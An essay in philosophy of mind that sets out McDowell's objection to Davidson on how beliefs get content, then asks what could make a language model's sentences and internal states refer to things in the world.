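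Altering a state doesn't settle what it stands for either. Suppose a researcher finds a state that is usually high when a patient has kidney disease, and that raising it makes the model recommend a test. She might conclude that the state stands for kidney disease. A colleague who had labelled the same records by what the doctor wrote could find the same state, get the same result by raising it, and conclude that it stands for the doctor's opinion. To choose between the labels, they need cases where the doctor made a mistake that the record reveals, which are the same cases an evaluator who sees only the model's answers would need. The record has to reveal the mistake because a text-only model receives the same input for a sick man and a healthy man with identical records, so neither its activations nor its answers can depend on which man is sick.

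## What is McDowell's objection to Davidson?

Using truth probes and bets to find out what a believer's states are about assumes that the states are about something. Davidson made the same assumption about the speakers he wanted to interpret. In *Mind and World* (1994), the philosopher John McDowell argued that Davidson's own account of belief didn't entitle him to it. McDowell's objection concerns the constitutive question, since he doubts that the facts available to Davidson's interpreter could make it the case that anyone believes anything about the world. He doesn't deny that interpreters need charity, or that anyone they interpret correctly will turn out to have mostly true beliefs.

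Suppose a woman looks out of a window, sees snow and comes to believe that it is snowing. The snow exerts a *causal constraint* on her belief if it causes the belief, and a *rational constraint* if it gives her a reason for it. A blow on the head might cause her to believe that it was snowing without giving her any reason to. McDowell and Davidson agree that the world causes many of our beliefs. McDowell thinks it must also give us reasons for some of them, because otherwise none of our beliefs would be about the world.

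### Where do reasons run out?

Pietroski (1996), in *Critical Notice*, uses Holmes and Watson to illustrate the problem. They observe the same scene, but at first only Holmes judges that a snake killed the victim, because he believes that the victim's skin has certain marks and that snake bites leave such marks. Watson changes his mind once he sees these reasons, so their disagreement was not just a matter of the scene causing them to have different beliefs. But Holmes will eventually run out of other beliefs to cite, which raises the question of what reason he has for thinking that the skin is marked.

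He could answer by pointing to bare sensory input, which reaches him before he applies any concepts to it. Wilfrid Sellars attacked this idea in 1956 as the *Myth of the Given*. Sellars held that when we say someone knows something, we place their state in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than merely describing it. Believers in the Given want something outside this space to justify the beliefs inside it.

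McDowell argues that only something that represents the world as being a certain way can justify a belief. A reason supports a belief by implying it or making it more probable, and a bare sensation can't do either, because it doesn't represent the skin as marked or as unmarked. Holmes couldn't help having the sensation, and perhaps nobody could blame him for the belief it produced. But being "exempt from blame", as McDowell puts it, is different from being justified. If a crowd pushes someone through a door, she isn't to blame for being in the room, but the push wasn't her reason for going in.

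Davidson also rejects the Given, and concludes that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". On this view, called *coherentism*, sensations cause beliefs but don't justify them, so Holmes's belief about the marks must get its support from his other beliefs.

McDowell objects that this would leave thought as "a frictionless spinning in a void". Holmes could adjust his beliefs to each other indefinitely, but nothing in the world would ever be a reason for him to adjust them. Byrne (1996), in *Spin Control*, illustrates the intuitive worry with fairy stories, which can be perfectly coherent without anyone being justified in believing them. The worry makes the Given attractive again, since it at least promised that something outside thought would constrain it. McDowell describes philosophers as stuck on a seesaw, driven back and forth between the two positions.

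Davidson could fairly reply that he never put anyone in a void, since he thinks the world acts on believers all the time. As Liang (2002) explains in *Experience and Rational External Constraint*, Davidson accepts that beliefs need both a rational constraint and an external one, but he thinks other beliefs supply the reasons and the world supplies the causes. McDowell disagrees, insisting that the same thing must supply both.

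### Why isn't this ordinary scepticism?

A sceptic who asks whether most of our beliefs are false assumes that we have beliefs. McDowell calls this a shallow form of scepticism. He wants to know what entitles us to regard a state of the woman at the window as a belief that it is snowing, which is true if it is snowing and false if it isn't. Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true doesn't address this, even if it succeeds.

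On McDowell's view, a creature whose states the world merely caused, without giving it reasons for them, would be much like a weathercock. A weathercock can track the wind very reliably, but it doesn't judge that the wind is in the west, and if it rusts and sticks, it hasn't been careless. Davidson's believers are more complicated, because their beliefs also give them reasons for other beliefs. McDowell would presumably reply that this assumes the beliefs have content, which is the point in question, since states without content couldn't be reasons for anything.

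He set out the worry as an argument in "Experiencing the World", a lecture he gave in 1999 and Willaschek (2000) published in *Reason and Nature*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Thinking is about the world only if it is answerable to the impressions that the world makes on our senses.
2. These impressions are natural events, and thinking can't be answerable to a natural event.
3. So no thinking is about the world.

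The conclusion is absurd, so at least one premise must be false. Davidson accepts that impressions can't be reasons and denies that thinking has to answer to them. McDowell thinks it does have to answer to them, and that impressions can be reasons even though they are natural events. He doesn't offer a theory of how content is possible, because he thinks nobody will feel the need for one after giving up the faulty premise.

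McDowell argues that, since both premises are tempting, a good treatment should explain away the appeal of whichever one it rejects. He tries to do this for the second premise, whereas Davidson, he says, discards the first "as it were by force". This is a fair complaint about how much Davidson explains, but it is a weak argument for the first premise, since someone might reject a false claim without knowing why it appeals to people.

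### What does a brain in a vat believe?

Suppose a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat and uses a computer to stimulate it, so that everything seems to the brain just as it does to a woman reading a book. The woman may wonder how she knows that she isn't such a brain. Richard Rorty reported Davidson's remark that it would be correct to interpret a brain in a vat as having mostly true beliefs about its electronic surroundings. McDowell took this remark as an answer to the woman's question.

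Reynolds reached a similar verdict about his replicas of human beings in empty space. In the brain's case, a state of the computer regularly causes the thought "There is a book", so an interpreter takes the thought to be about that state, and on that interpretation the thought is true.

McDowell says this reply "works the wrong way round". The woman was afraid that her thinking might be out of touch with the things around her. According to the reply, her beliefs would be mostly true in either case, but only because what they are about would depend on which case she is in. McDowell argues that this makes her grip on what she believes seem weaker than she had thought.

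He says the reply doesn't imply that she is wrong about what her own beliefs are about. If she protests that she is thinking about a book and not about electronics, the interpreter can agree, having reinterpreted "a book" everywhere, including in her statements about her own thoughts. Those statements therefore come out true as well.

McDowell objects that the interpreter has replaced paper with electronics "without changing how things strike the believer". Interpretation should capture how the woman is in touch with her world. But he thinks that if someone could exchange all the objects of her beliefs while everything seemed the same to her, the account contains no real idea of her being in touch with anything in particular. He says the objects become merely "noumenal" for her, using Kant's word for what lies beyond any possible experience.

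This is why McDowell thinks that Davidson's argument takes content for granted. The interpreter starts with states that she already counts as beliefs, then works out which surroundings would make most of them true. If these states are about something, she may be able to find out what in this way. But McDowell thinks that her method can't explain how they could be about anything. His evidence is the vat case, where the interpreter supplies all the connections with the computer and the believer is unaware of them.

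Olav Gjelsvik objected that Davidson would never accept McDowell's description of the case. For Davidson, how things strike someone is a matter of what she believes, and McDowell had just admitted that her beliefs change with her surroundings. McDowell replied that he was discussing a thought each of us can have, "Perhaps I am a brain in a vat", and not what an interpreter would find in an actual vat. Anyone who has this thought holds her present consciousness fixed and imagines two different causes of it. Davidson's remark can reassure her only if it means that her consciousness would be the same either way and that this doesn't matter. McDowell also regretted relying so heavily on a secondhand report of something Davidson had said aloud, so it is uncertain whether Davidson ever held the view that the example counts against.

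Byrne thinks the example raises a serious difficulty, but that a follower of Davidson can avoid it. The difficulty arises only if the brain has the same *phenomenology* as the woman, meaning that what it is like to be the brain is the same as what it is like to be her. Davidson could deny this in either of two ways.

He could adopt *intentionalism*, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. The brain's states represent electronics and the woman's represent books, so he could then say that their experiences feel quite different. (Davidson didn't think experiences represent anything, so Byrne suggests tying phenomenology to the content of beliefs instead.) But then two exactly similar brains could have very different experiences because of what lies outside them, which many people will find hard to believe.

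Alternatively, Davidson could say that the brain is no more open to interpretation than "a pickled walnut" and has no beliefs. If there can be no experience without content, the brain has no experiences either. Byrne notes that McDowell can hardly object, since McDowell wrote elsewhere in 1994 that a brain's going through the right motions is no reason to suppose that there is a mind in it. This seems the better of the two replies for Davidson, because he thought that beliefs get their content from a history of interacting with things. But he would have to give up the claim that the brain's beliefs are mostly true.

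Pietroski objects to the step from the example to its conclusion, pointing out that "strike" is ambiguous. In one sense, different things are striking the woman and the brain. Even if everything feels the same to them, McDowell still has to show that this puts the objects of their beliefs out of reach, and to do so without ruling out *externalism* in general, which is the view that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's history and surroundings.

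Suppose one man is looking at Anna and another at her identical twin Beth, and each thinks "She looks tired". Their experiences might be indistinguishable, and neither man would have noticed if someone had swapped the sisters beforehand. Yet one is thinking about Anna and the other about Beth, and it would be odd to say that neither is in touch with anyone. So the objects of a belief aren't noumenal merely because they could change without the believer noticing. McDowell could answer that each man sees the woman he is thinking about, and that seeing her gives him a reason for his belief. But then his objection rests on his claim that experience provides reasons, and the vat adds little to that claim.

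### How could an experience be a reason?

McDowell starts his own proposal by amending Davidson's slogan. He says that only something "in the space of concepts" can be a reason for a belief, but that this space contains experiences as well as beliefs. When the woman looks out of the window, she sees *that it is snowing*, and this is what she goes on to believe. She doesn't first receive a raw sensation and then apply the concept of snow to it.

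An experience of this kind still differs from a belief. McDowell uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions and one line looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has measured both lines and knows they are equal. The world gives her experience this content without her agreement, but she can still decide whether to believe it. McDowell needs experience to be passive because otherwise it couldn't constrain her thinking from outside, and he needs judgement to be free because otherwise she couldn't be responsible for it.

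McDowell explains what it means for concepts to be at work in an experience by drawing on Peter Geach's account of judgement, which compares judging with speaking. Someone who judges that snow is white combines her concepts of snow and whiteness much as a speaker combines words in a sentence. McDowell says that concepts combine in the same way in an experience, except that the world brings them together rather than the person.

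If the woman is not misled, the content of her experience is also a fact, namely that it is snowing. Holmes can therefore stop giving reasons when he gets to the marks on the skin. He sees that they are there, and no unconceptualised input comes between the marks and his belief.

This leaves the premise that natural events can't be reasons. McDowell thinks people accept it because they assume that everything natural is the sort of thing natural science explains. But people acquire a "second nature" when they learn a language. A German speaker who overhears "Es schneit" can't help hearing it as a remark about snow. Her understanding is as natural as the sound waves, even though she had to learn the language and physics doesn't describe what she understands. McDowell holds that perception in general can be like this.

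McDowell's proposal has awkward consequences. If experience requires concepts, and concepts come with language, then animals and babies don't have experiences in his sense, only a perceptual sensitivity to their surroundings. Pietroski raises another difficulty, about what the senses take in. Suppose someone doesn't realise that Fido and Rex are the same dog. She can believe that Fido is barking without believing that Rex is, so McDowell, following Gottlob Frege, counts these as two different thoughts. But there is only one barking dog. If the world simply imprints itself on her, it is unclear why it should imprint one thought and not the other. McDowell may be able to explain this through the concepts she brings to the experience, but Pietroski says the explanation needs more detail.

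### Do reasons need concepts?

Someone might agree that experience must provide reasons but doubt that it has to be conceptual. Gareth Evans held that experiences have *non-conceptual content*. They represent the world as being a certain way, but a person can have them without the concepts needed to describe the world that way. On this view, a child's experience could represent a tile as square before the child could judge that anything was square. Christopher Peacocke argued that such an experience can justify the belief that the tile is square, because the tile will be square if the person's senses are working properly.

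Davidson rejected the Given because he thought a sensation has no content and so can't bear any logical relation to a belief. Evans and Peacocke are defending something different, since an experience that represents the tile as square does have content. Byrne points out that it could even have the same content as the belief.

McDowell needs a further argument, so he claims that if something is the woman's reason, she must be able to state it, at least minimally. An ordinary person knows nothing about Peacocke's theory of non-conceptual content, so McDowell concludes that the facts Peacocke mentions aren't her reasons. Pietroski questions whether having a reason always requires being able to state it. Someone may have to make some judgements for reasons she can't state before she can learn to state her reasons for other judgements.

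Byrne grants the link but argues that McDowell's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose someone asks the woman why she thinks the tile is square and she replies, "Because it looks square." She needs the concept *square* to state this reason, but she already needed it to judge that the tile was square. Her reply doesn't show that she needed the concept for the tile to look that way to her. So an experience could be available to her as a reason, in words she understands, even if she could have had it without the concept.

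This is a strong objection to McDowell's claim about concepts, but it doesn't address his claim that experience must provide reasons of some kind. Byrne asks what would be so bad if McDowell were right about what reasons are, and our beliefs about the things we see had only reliable causes, which Byrne calls "schmeasons". McDowell would say that it would then be mysterious how the beliefs could be about the world. Byrne can see why it might be puzzling if people had beliefs about dogs although no dog had ever affected anyone, but he sees no puzzle once dogs regularly cause the beliefs, whether or not they also justify them.

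### Can causes fix content without being reasons?

Davidson thought they could, and said so in his 1999 reply to McDowell's paper "Scheme-Content Dualism and Empiricism". Liang quotes the reply at length. Davidson began by rejecting the suggestion that he kept causes and reasons apart. He had argued since the 1960s that a person's reasons for acting also cause the action. If someone opens her umbrella because she believes that it is raining, the belief is both her reason for opening it and a cause of her doing so. He added that what the senses deliver is perceptual beliefs, and that these do have "an ultimate evidential role". Each can still be revised in the light of further experience, memory and general knowledge.

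Davidson then explained how he thought such beliefs get their content. Any belief has a chain of causes running from the believer's nerve endings back, as he said elsewhere, to the big bang. Something has to determine which of these causes the belief is about. His answer was *triangulation*, in which two people respond to the same thing and to each other.

Suppose a child is learning the word "table". The child makes the sound in the presence of some objects, and a teacher approves when the teacher also groups those objects together. The child and the teacher are each responding to the table and to each other. "Table" could not mean something at their nerve endings, because each has different ones, or the big bang, because it is a cause of everything they say. The two chains of causes meet at the table. Davidson held that the type of cause repeatedly picked out in this way constitutes the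 content of the child's sentence and of the belief it expresses.

Davidson thought the second person was needed for another reason too. A believer has to appreciate that her beliefs may be false, and he held that only communication could teach her this. But all the relations in the triangle are causal. The table doesn't give the child a reason for anything until she has beliefs, and by then the causes have already determined what her first beliefs are about.

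Triangulation answers the charge that Davidson assumed beliefs have content without explaining how. It also makes the brain-in-a-vat example seem less relevant, because a brain that has only ever exchanged signals with a computer may have had no one to triangulate with.

Liang suggests two rejoinders on McDowell's behalf. One concerns Davidson's remark that we revise beliefs in the light of further perceptual experience. If experience has no content, how can it give us a reason to revise anything? Davidson has a good answer, which is that a new perceptual belief gives us the reason. Someone who believes that a pond is frozen and then sees a duck swimming on it forms a belief about the duck that conflicts with the old belief.

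Liang's other reply is that triangulation presupposes content. The teacher in the example can think about tables before the lesson starts, and somebody must have taught the teacher. Davidson might not object, since he never promised to explain thought to someone who had no concept of it. But it means he has explained only how a newcomer's words come to be about tables in a community of people who already think about them, whereas McDowell was asking how anyone's words could be about tables at all.

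Coll Mármol (2007), in *Conceptual schemes and empiricism*, argues that McDowell's question of how concepts acquire content doesn't arise. We can imagine concepts that nobody has connected with anything, but an empty system of beliefs makes no sense, because a belief is by definition a belief that something is so. On this reading, McDowell can ask his question only if he first separates a scheme of concepts from the experience that fills it. Davidson had argued in 1974 that nobody could draw this distinction, because there is no way to tell one scheme from another.

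This defence relies too heavily on the meaning of "belief", because it assumes that the states Davidson describes are beliefs. McDowell accepts that beliefs have content, but he can still ask whether those states count as beliefs if the only reasons for them are other such states.

According to Liang, Robert Brandom defends Davidson differently, by locating the external rational constraint on the speaker's beliefs in the interpreter. She can see the snow as well as hear the speaker, so she can judge whether the speaker is responding to it correctly. The world then makes the speaker's beliefs right or wrong by the interpreter's standards. McDowell would presumably answer that this gives the interpreter a reason, whereas he was looking for one that the speaker has. Pietroski thinks that Davidson needn't look for anything further. If Davidson is right about what it is to have thoughts, then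 being correctly interpretable as thinking about snow may be all there is to having one's thinking constrained by snow. McDowell feels that this leaves out a more robust connection, but he would have to show what is wrong with Davidson's theory of interpretation, not just feel that something is missing.

### What did McDowell change in 2008?

In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008), McDowell gave up the claim that an experience has the same kind of content as a judgement. *McDowell and the Contents of Intuition* (Browning 2019) explains that he did so largely in response to Charles Travis. McDowell now said that judgements have *discursive* content, which someone could put into a clause beginning with "that", and that experiences have *intuitional* content, which presents things and their visible features without yet asserting anything about them.

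McDowell's example is a bird in plain view. Someone who knows about birds can tell just by looking that it is a cardinal. Someone who doesn't may see it equally well, and their experience may present its shape and colour in the same way. McDowell's earlier view committed him to saying that the expert's experience had the content that this is a cardinal. He now said that experience presents the bird to both, and that only the expert can recognise it as a cardinal.

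The revision also addresses an objection that Davidson raised in 1999. If an experience has the content that it is snowing, and the world caused it through the senses, it looks very much like a perceptual belief. McDowell would then only have renamed something that Davidson already accepted as a reason. An experience that shows the snow without asserting anything is easier to tell apart from a belief.

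Moving experience away from belief brings it closer to Evans's view of it. McDowell insists that intuitional content is still conceptual, because it comes in a form that the person could put into words. Tim Crane has pointed out that many who believe in non-conceptual content could accept this too, since they also think that people put into words what they have seen. *Intuitional Content or Avoiding the Myth of the Given* argues that the notion of intuitional content is incoherent, because it requires contents that are about the empirical world but could never need revising. Browning also criticises the notion.

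### Which version of the objection survives?

McDowell's broadest claim was that if only beliefs justify beliefs, no belief could be about the world. He hasn't established this, because Davidson has an account of how causes settle what a belief is about, and McDowell never says clearly what more a belief would need to have content at all. The version of his objection that relies on the brain in a vat is no stronger, since it works only against someone who grants that the brain's experience would be just like ours and thinks this doesn't matter.

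A narrower objection still holds. Davidson explains why an interpreter should say that the woman's belief is about snow, but he doesn't explain how the snow itself gives *her* a reason to believe anything. She would say she believes it is snowing because she can see the snow. On his account, the snow causes her belief, but the only reasons she could give for it are her other beliefs.

This objection assumes that seeing something is more than acquiring a belief because of it. The woman's experience has to show her the snow, and in doing so give her a reason she can recognise. The objection doesn't require that what she is shown has the form of a sentence, an idea McDowell himself dropped. If Byrne is right, it also doesn't require that she must have the concept of snow to see snow.

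As it stands, this is an objection to Davidson's account of why people are justified in believing what they see. It becomes an objection about content only with the further premise that a being with no such experiences, whose beliefs were backed only by causes and other beliefs, would not be thinking about the world at all. McDowell finds this premise compelling, and he appeals to its intuitive pull in his 1999 lecture in Willaschek's volume. Davidson could reject the premise and still agree that the woman at the window sees the snow.

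## What ties a language model's words to things in the world?

Davidson's account of triangulation relies on a child and a teacher who can both respond to the table they are talking about. A text-only language model has processed the word "table" a great many times, but without a table or a teacher present.

What a language model's sentences mean and what the model believes are separate questions. If a medical report contains the sentence "The patient has kidney disease", a photocopy of that sentence means the same thing, though the photocopier believes nothing about the patient. A theory could likewise explain how a model's sentences have their ordinary meanings without explaining what the model believes, if it believes anything.

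### What can typed answers show?

Davidson applied his theory to computers in "Turing's Test" (1990). Alan Turing had proposed a test in 1950 in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by 2000 a computer would have a 30% chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes. Millière and Buckner say that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

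Davidson removed the person from Turing's test because he didn't want the result to depend on tricks or on how clever the person was. His interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it thinks. Davidson accepted that grammatical, relevant and well-informed answers could hardly be an accident, and that knowledge of English and of the world must lie behind them. But that knowledge might be the programmer's. A programmer who knows what "dog" means could write rules for combining "dog" with other words, and the object could then produce true sentences about dogs without meaning anything by them.

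Asking more questions won't help, because the interrogator sees only how the object's words depend on other words. He also needs to see how they depend on things he can observe too. Davidson therefore wanted to bring the object into the open, where the interrogator could watch it interact with its surroundings. Davidson accepted outward behaviour as evidence, but thought typed answers were too small a part of it.

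Anyone who tests a text-only model by asking it questions faces a serious problem. The model learns to use "dog" from patterns in text rather than from rules someone wrote for it, but the people who wrote the text knew about dogs. The questioner therefore can't tell from the model's answers whether the model knows about them too.

Another of Davidson's doubts applies less well to current models. In "Representation and Interpretation", he considered a computer that stores the departure time of a flight from Turin to London. He denied that it knows when the flight leaves, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He thought that having one belief requires having many others. A current model can answer many questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays, so it is much harder to fault for having too few connections between its sentences.

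### Does content depend on history?

Davidson also thought that an object could respond to dogs perfectly and still not mean dogs. He borrowed an argument from Hilary Putnam about someone who has never met a dog but has often met "cogs", Davidson's name for creatures that look exactly like dogs. This person learned the word "dog" from cogs, so they are mistaken when they meet a real dog and say "That's a dog". Everyone else would say the same thing on seeing the dog, and differs from this person only in how they learned the word.

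Davidson's best-known example, from 1987, is *Swampman*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks away, greets Davidson's friends and seems to speak English. Davidson concluded that it has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it can't recognise friends it has never met and never learned what "house" means. He didn't object to its strange origin as such, or to unusual materials. He said that if he discovered a friend was made of silicon, he wouldn't change his mind about the friend's thoughts.

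Many philosophers find this hard to accept. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them "Swampman intuitionists", because they find it obvious that the replica would have states with content. In *Davidson on Turing*, Kuczynski grants that a causal link to an object is part of some concepts, but argues that Davidson's case against Turing is fallacious.

Davidson's Swampman case has an analogue for language models. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. The two networks would give the same probabilities in response to every prompt, so no behavioural evaluation could distinguish them. If Davidson was right, only the trained network could mean anything by its outputs, and even a complete record of how a system would respond to every prompt wouldn't determine the content of its beliefs.

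Davidson pointed out that we can usually infer how a person learned to speak just from seeing that she is a person, but with a computer, someone has to tell us or we have to watch it learn. Developers can tell an evaluator something about a model's history because they know what text they trained it on.

It is less clear whether a history of reading is enough. Davidson said that a thought about squid must trace back causally to squid. The training text traces back to them, since people saw squid and wrote about them. He didn't say how direct the route had to be, but he wrote that nobody knows a person they have never seen, talked to or corresponded with, which suggests that letters could sometimes be enough. However, he also required numerous links between a speaker's words and the speaker's own experience, and a text-only model's experience, if it has any, is of text. He would probably have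 denied that such a model means squid by "squid".

### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a similar conclusion in 2020 without relying on Davidson. In their story, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands, but is extremely good at spotting patterns, taps the cable. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

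The octopus can keep up small talk. When the islander describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it replies with the kind of praise that followed similar messages in the past. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on *form*, the words themselves, can't learn *meaning*, which they understood as the relation between words and what people use them to communicate. Stevan Harnad had made a related point in 1990 about learning a language from a dictionary written in that language, where each definition leads only to more words.

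The octopus story includes a prediction that now looks wrong. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because their training text includes a great deal that people have written about both, whereas the octopus had listened to only two people. The story also includes the claim that a system could give good advice without understanding any of it, and good advice wouldn't refute that. A sceptic who makes this claim can't then cite a model's mistakes as the reason for doubting that it understands, and has to argue from a theory of meaning instead. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, deny that there is any problem about how a model's symbols connect with the world, and advise readers to ignore the octopus altogether.

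### Can a word keep its reference when a program repeats it?

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) think that the octopus argument overlooks where words come from. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Gödel proved it. Lucy had never heard of Peano before, and the one thing she now believes about him is false. When she tells her teacher what she has read, she still says something false about Peano, and not something true about Gödel. (Neil Wilson's rule for interpreting "Caesar", which picks whoever makes most of the speaker's statements true, would give the wrong answer here.)

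The usual explanation comes from Saul Kripke. Speakers pass a name along a chain that leads back to the person who bears it, and Lucy is the latest link. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can be a link too. Its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", in a phrase that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, rather than bare shapes.

Kripke also required that a person who receives a name intend to use it as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. This condition causes trouble for the view because a model may be unable to form such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, because most speakers couldn't state it, and that they know of no clear argument that models lack it. Millière and Buckner describe two other replies from 2025. Steffen Koch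 argues that a model's design can substitute for the intention, because its makers built it to continue past patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the condition and holds that mechanical repetition is enough.

So far this concerns single words, but models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald use simpler devices to explain how these sentences could inherit a meaning. If the wind blows a page into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, even though no human intended anything by it. A program that copies words at random from human writing also preserves each word's meaning. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, just as it would mean nothing if the wind had blown sand into the same shape. A third program takes a human sentence and exchanges one name for another,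 producing "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, so it must mean something, and it does because the program preserved the structure that joined the words in the original.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve a more general property, *intelligibility*. A text is intelligible if someone could understand it according to the conventions of its language. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the words in a model's output inherit their meanings from earlier uses of those words, and the way they combine into a sentence is also inherited from earlier text.

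The account has difficulty with new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but no chain of speakers connects it to him.

They consider whether some human's intention could make the model's words refer to things in the world. The designers may have intended the words to refer, but a team that wanted only to measure how probable sentences are could have built the same model. The user may have intended it, but the same prompt could have arisen by chance. If a reader's interpretation were enough, a frog that croaked something like "rain" only on nights before a rainy day would be talking about the weather. These problems lead them to the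 interpretationist proposal that the model itself has the intention. Pepp prefers a more modest explanation, that the model can have a particular thing in mind without having beliefs or intentions about it.

### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that intentions are necessary for familiar words as well as new ones. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, and they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye maintain that she has still said something false, because she meant the animal. If a model produced the same sentence and intended neither meaning, nothing would determine which kind of bat the sentence was about.

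They extend the argument to all words. Any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions, which requires beliefs and intentions. These needn't be conscious or easy to state. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and it's enough that the animal concept leads her to speak.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a language model's sentences are meaningful. The software that divides text into tokens doesn't divide it into units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same code whether the word refers to the animal or the club. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, and the same kind of network could learn from proteins or brain scans instead. In their view, people who find a model's sentences meaningful are pretending that a competent speaker wrote them, as they might with a sentence that an ant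 happened to trace in the sand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the pretence is useful and that people can gain knowledge from it.

The point about codes is weaker than it looks. "Bat" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, but by a later layer the list will differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket. Researchers could alter this later list and see whether the model starts writing about the wrong sort of bat. If it did, the model would have a separate internal state for each sense, and that state would help to produce its words. This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita, although they would want evidence that the state is a concept of an animal and not just a record of which words go together.

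In another argument, directed at Lederman and Mahowald, they imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns as English texts. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. So, they argue, models are sensitive only to patterns that usually go with being intelligible in English, not to whether text is intelligible.

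An externalist can accept most of this. If the website had used "Peano" for a different mathematician, Lucy would have read and repeated the same words, but she would have been talking about the other mathematician, even if nothing in her head were different. It's also doubtful that meanings could vary so much while the patterns in the texts stayed the same, unless the variation were as systematic as swapping Paris and Rome throughout a language.

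The externalists seem to have the better case about ordinary sentences. A doctor who reads "chronic kidney disease" in a model's output can take the words to mean what they mean in a textbook, without pretending anything about the model. Where a word is ambiguous and the context doesn't help, Hattiangadi and Schoubye may well be right that nothing determines which meaning it has.

### From the sentence to the belief

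In a footnote to an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald complain that Mandelkern and Linzen switch without comment between asking whether a speaker refers to something and whether a written word does. A photocopier can produce words that refer, but it doesn't refer to anything itself. Emma Borg (2025) makes a similar distinction. According to Millière and Buckner, she holds that a model's outputs have their ordinary meanings through deference to the linguistic community, but that the model lacks the "original intentionality" that understanding requires.

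Even if the model has beliefs, a sentence it sincerely produces may not give their content. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, and has no idea which kind of bat the person meant. She later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her word "bat" means whatever the other speaker meant by it. If that was the animal, her report is about an animal, but she believes only that somebody said something about a bat, not that an animal is stuck in the window.

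Similarly, when a model writes "He has kidney disease", the sentence could mean that the man has kidney disease, while the model believes only that an informed person would write this about him. The chain that connects the word "kidney" with kidneys can't show which of these the model believes, because both beliefs are partly about kidneys.

On the externalist accounts, though, a belief can be about something other than its nearest cause. The nearest cause of Lucy's belief was some text on a website, but her belief is about Peano. Similarly, the nearest causes of a text-only model's states are patterns of text, but if the model has beliefs at all, that doesn't prevent them from being about mathematicians or kidneys.

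### What would make an internal state about kidneys?

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2025) ask directly about the model's internal states. The network computes lists of numbers, called vectors, and they ask what could make a vector stand for kidneys and not just for the word "kidney". They call this the *vector grounding problem*.

Mollo and Millière's answer, which Millière and Buckner summarise, relies on the idea that a state represents what training selected it to track. Pretraining gives a model's vectors an indirect causal link to kidneys, for example, through the people who wrote about them. But it selects vectors only for helping to predict text, which gives them no obvious function involving kidneys. In posttraining, people rate the model's answers partly on whether they are true. Mollo and Millière argue that training can then preserve a vector because it helps the model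 get the facts right, and that this gives the vector the function of representing those facts.

Lederman and Mahowald object that models produce meaningful text before this stage. That is probably true, but the objection concerns text, and Mollo and Millière's theory can also apply to a model's internal states. A model that has only been pretrained might write meaningful sentences about kidneys even though nothing inside it yet has the function of representing kidneys.

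A harder problem is what the raters check the answers against. Suppose a model gives verdicts on 100 patients, and their doctors' notes are right about 90 of them and wrong about 10. If the raters mark the verdicts against the notes, a state that tracks what doctors write could score 100, while one that tracks the disease could score only 90. If they use later biopsies that show who was ill, the two scores are swapped. (The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the records contain enough information to reveal the doctors' mistakes.) Posttraining favours states that track the truth only to the extent that the raters' standard does, and on many subjects raters can check answers against little except what informed people have written.

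### Do images, tools and training on results help?

Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for representing the world. Davidson also held that sensors aren't sufficient. He considered a computer programmed to say "That's a dog" when a dog is in range of its sensors. He said this alone wouldn't show that the computer meant anything, because someone might have built in the connection without the computer ever having learned about dogs. Many current models, however, learn to connect words with images during training, so they have some history with dogs, even if it consists of photographs.

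Images make a larger difference to what an interpreter can find out. A text-only model has to treat two men with identical records alike. A model that also receives their kidney scans can answer differently about each. The interpreter can look at the same scans, point out a shadow the model missed, and see whether it changes its answer. This is much closer to the triangle Davidson described.

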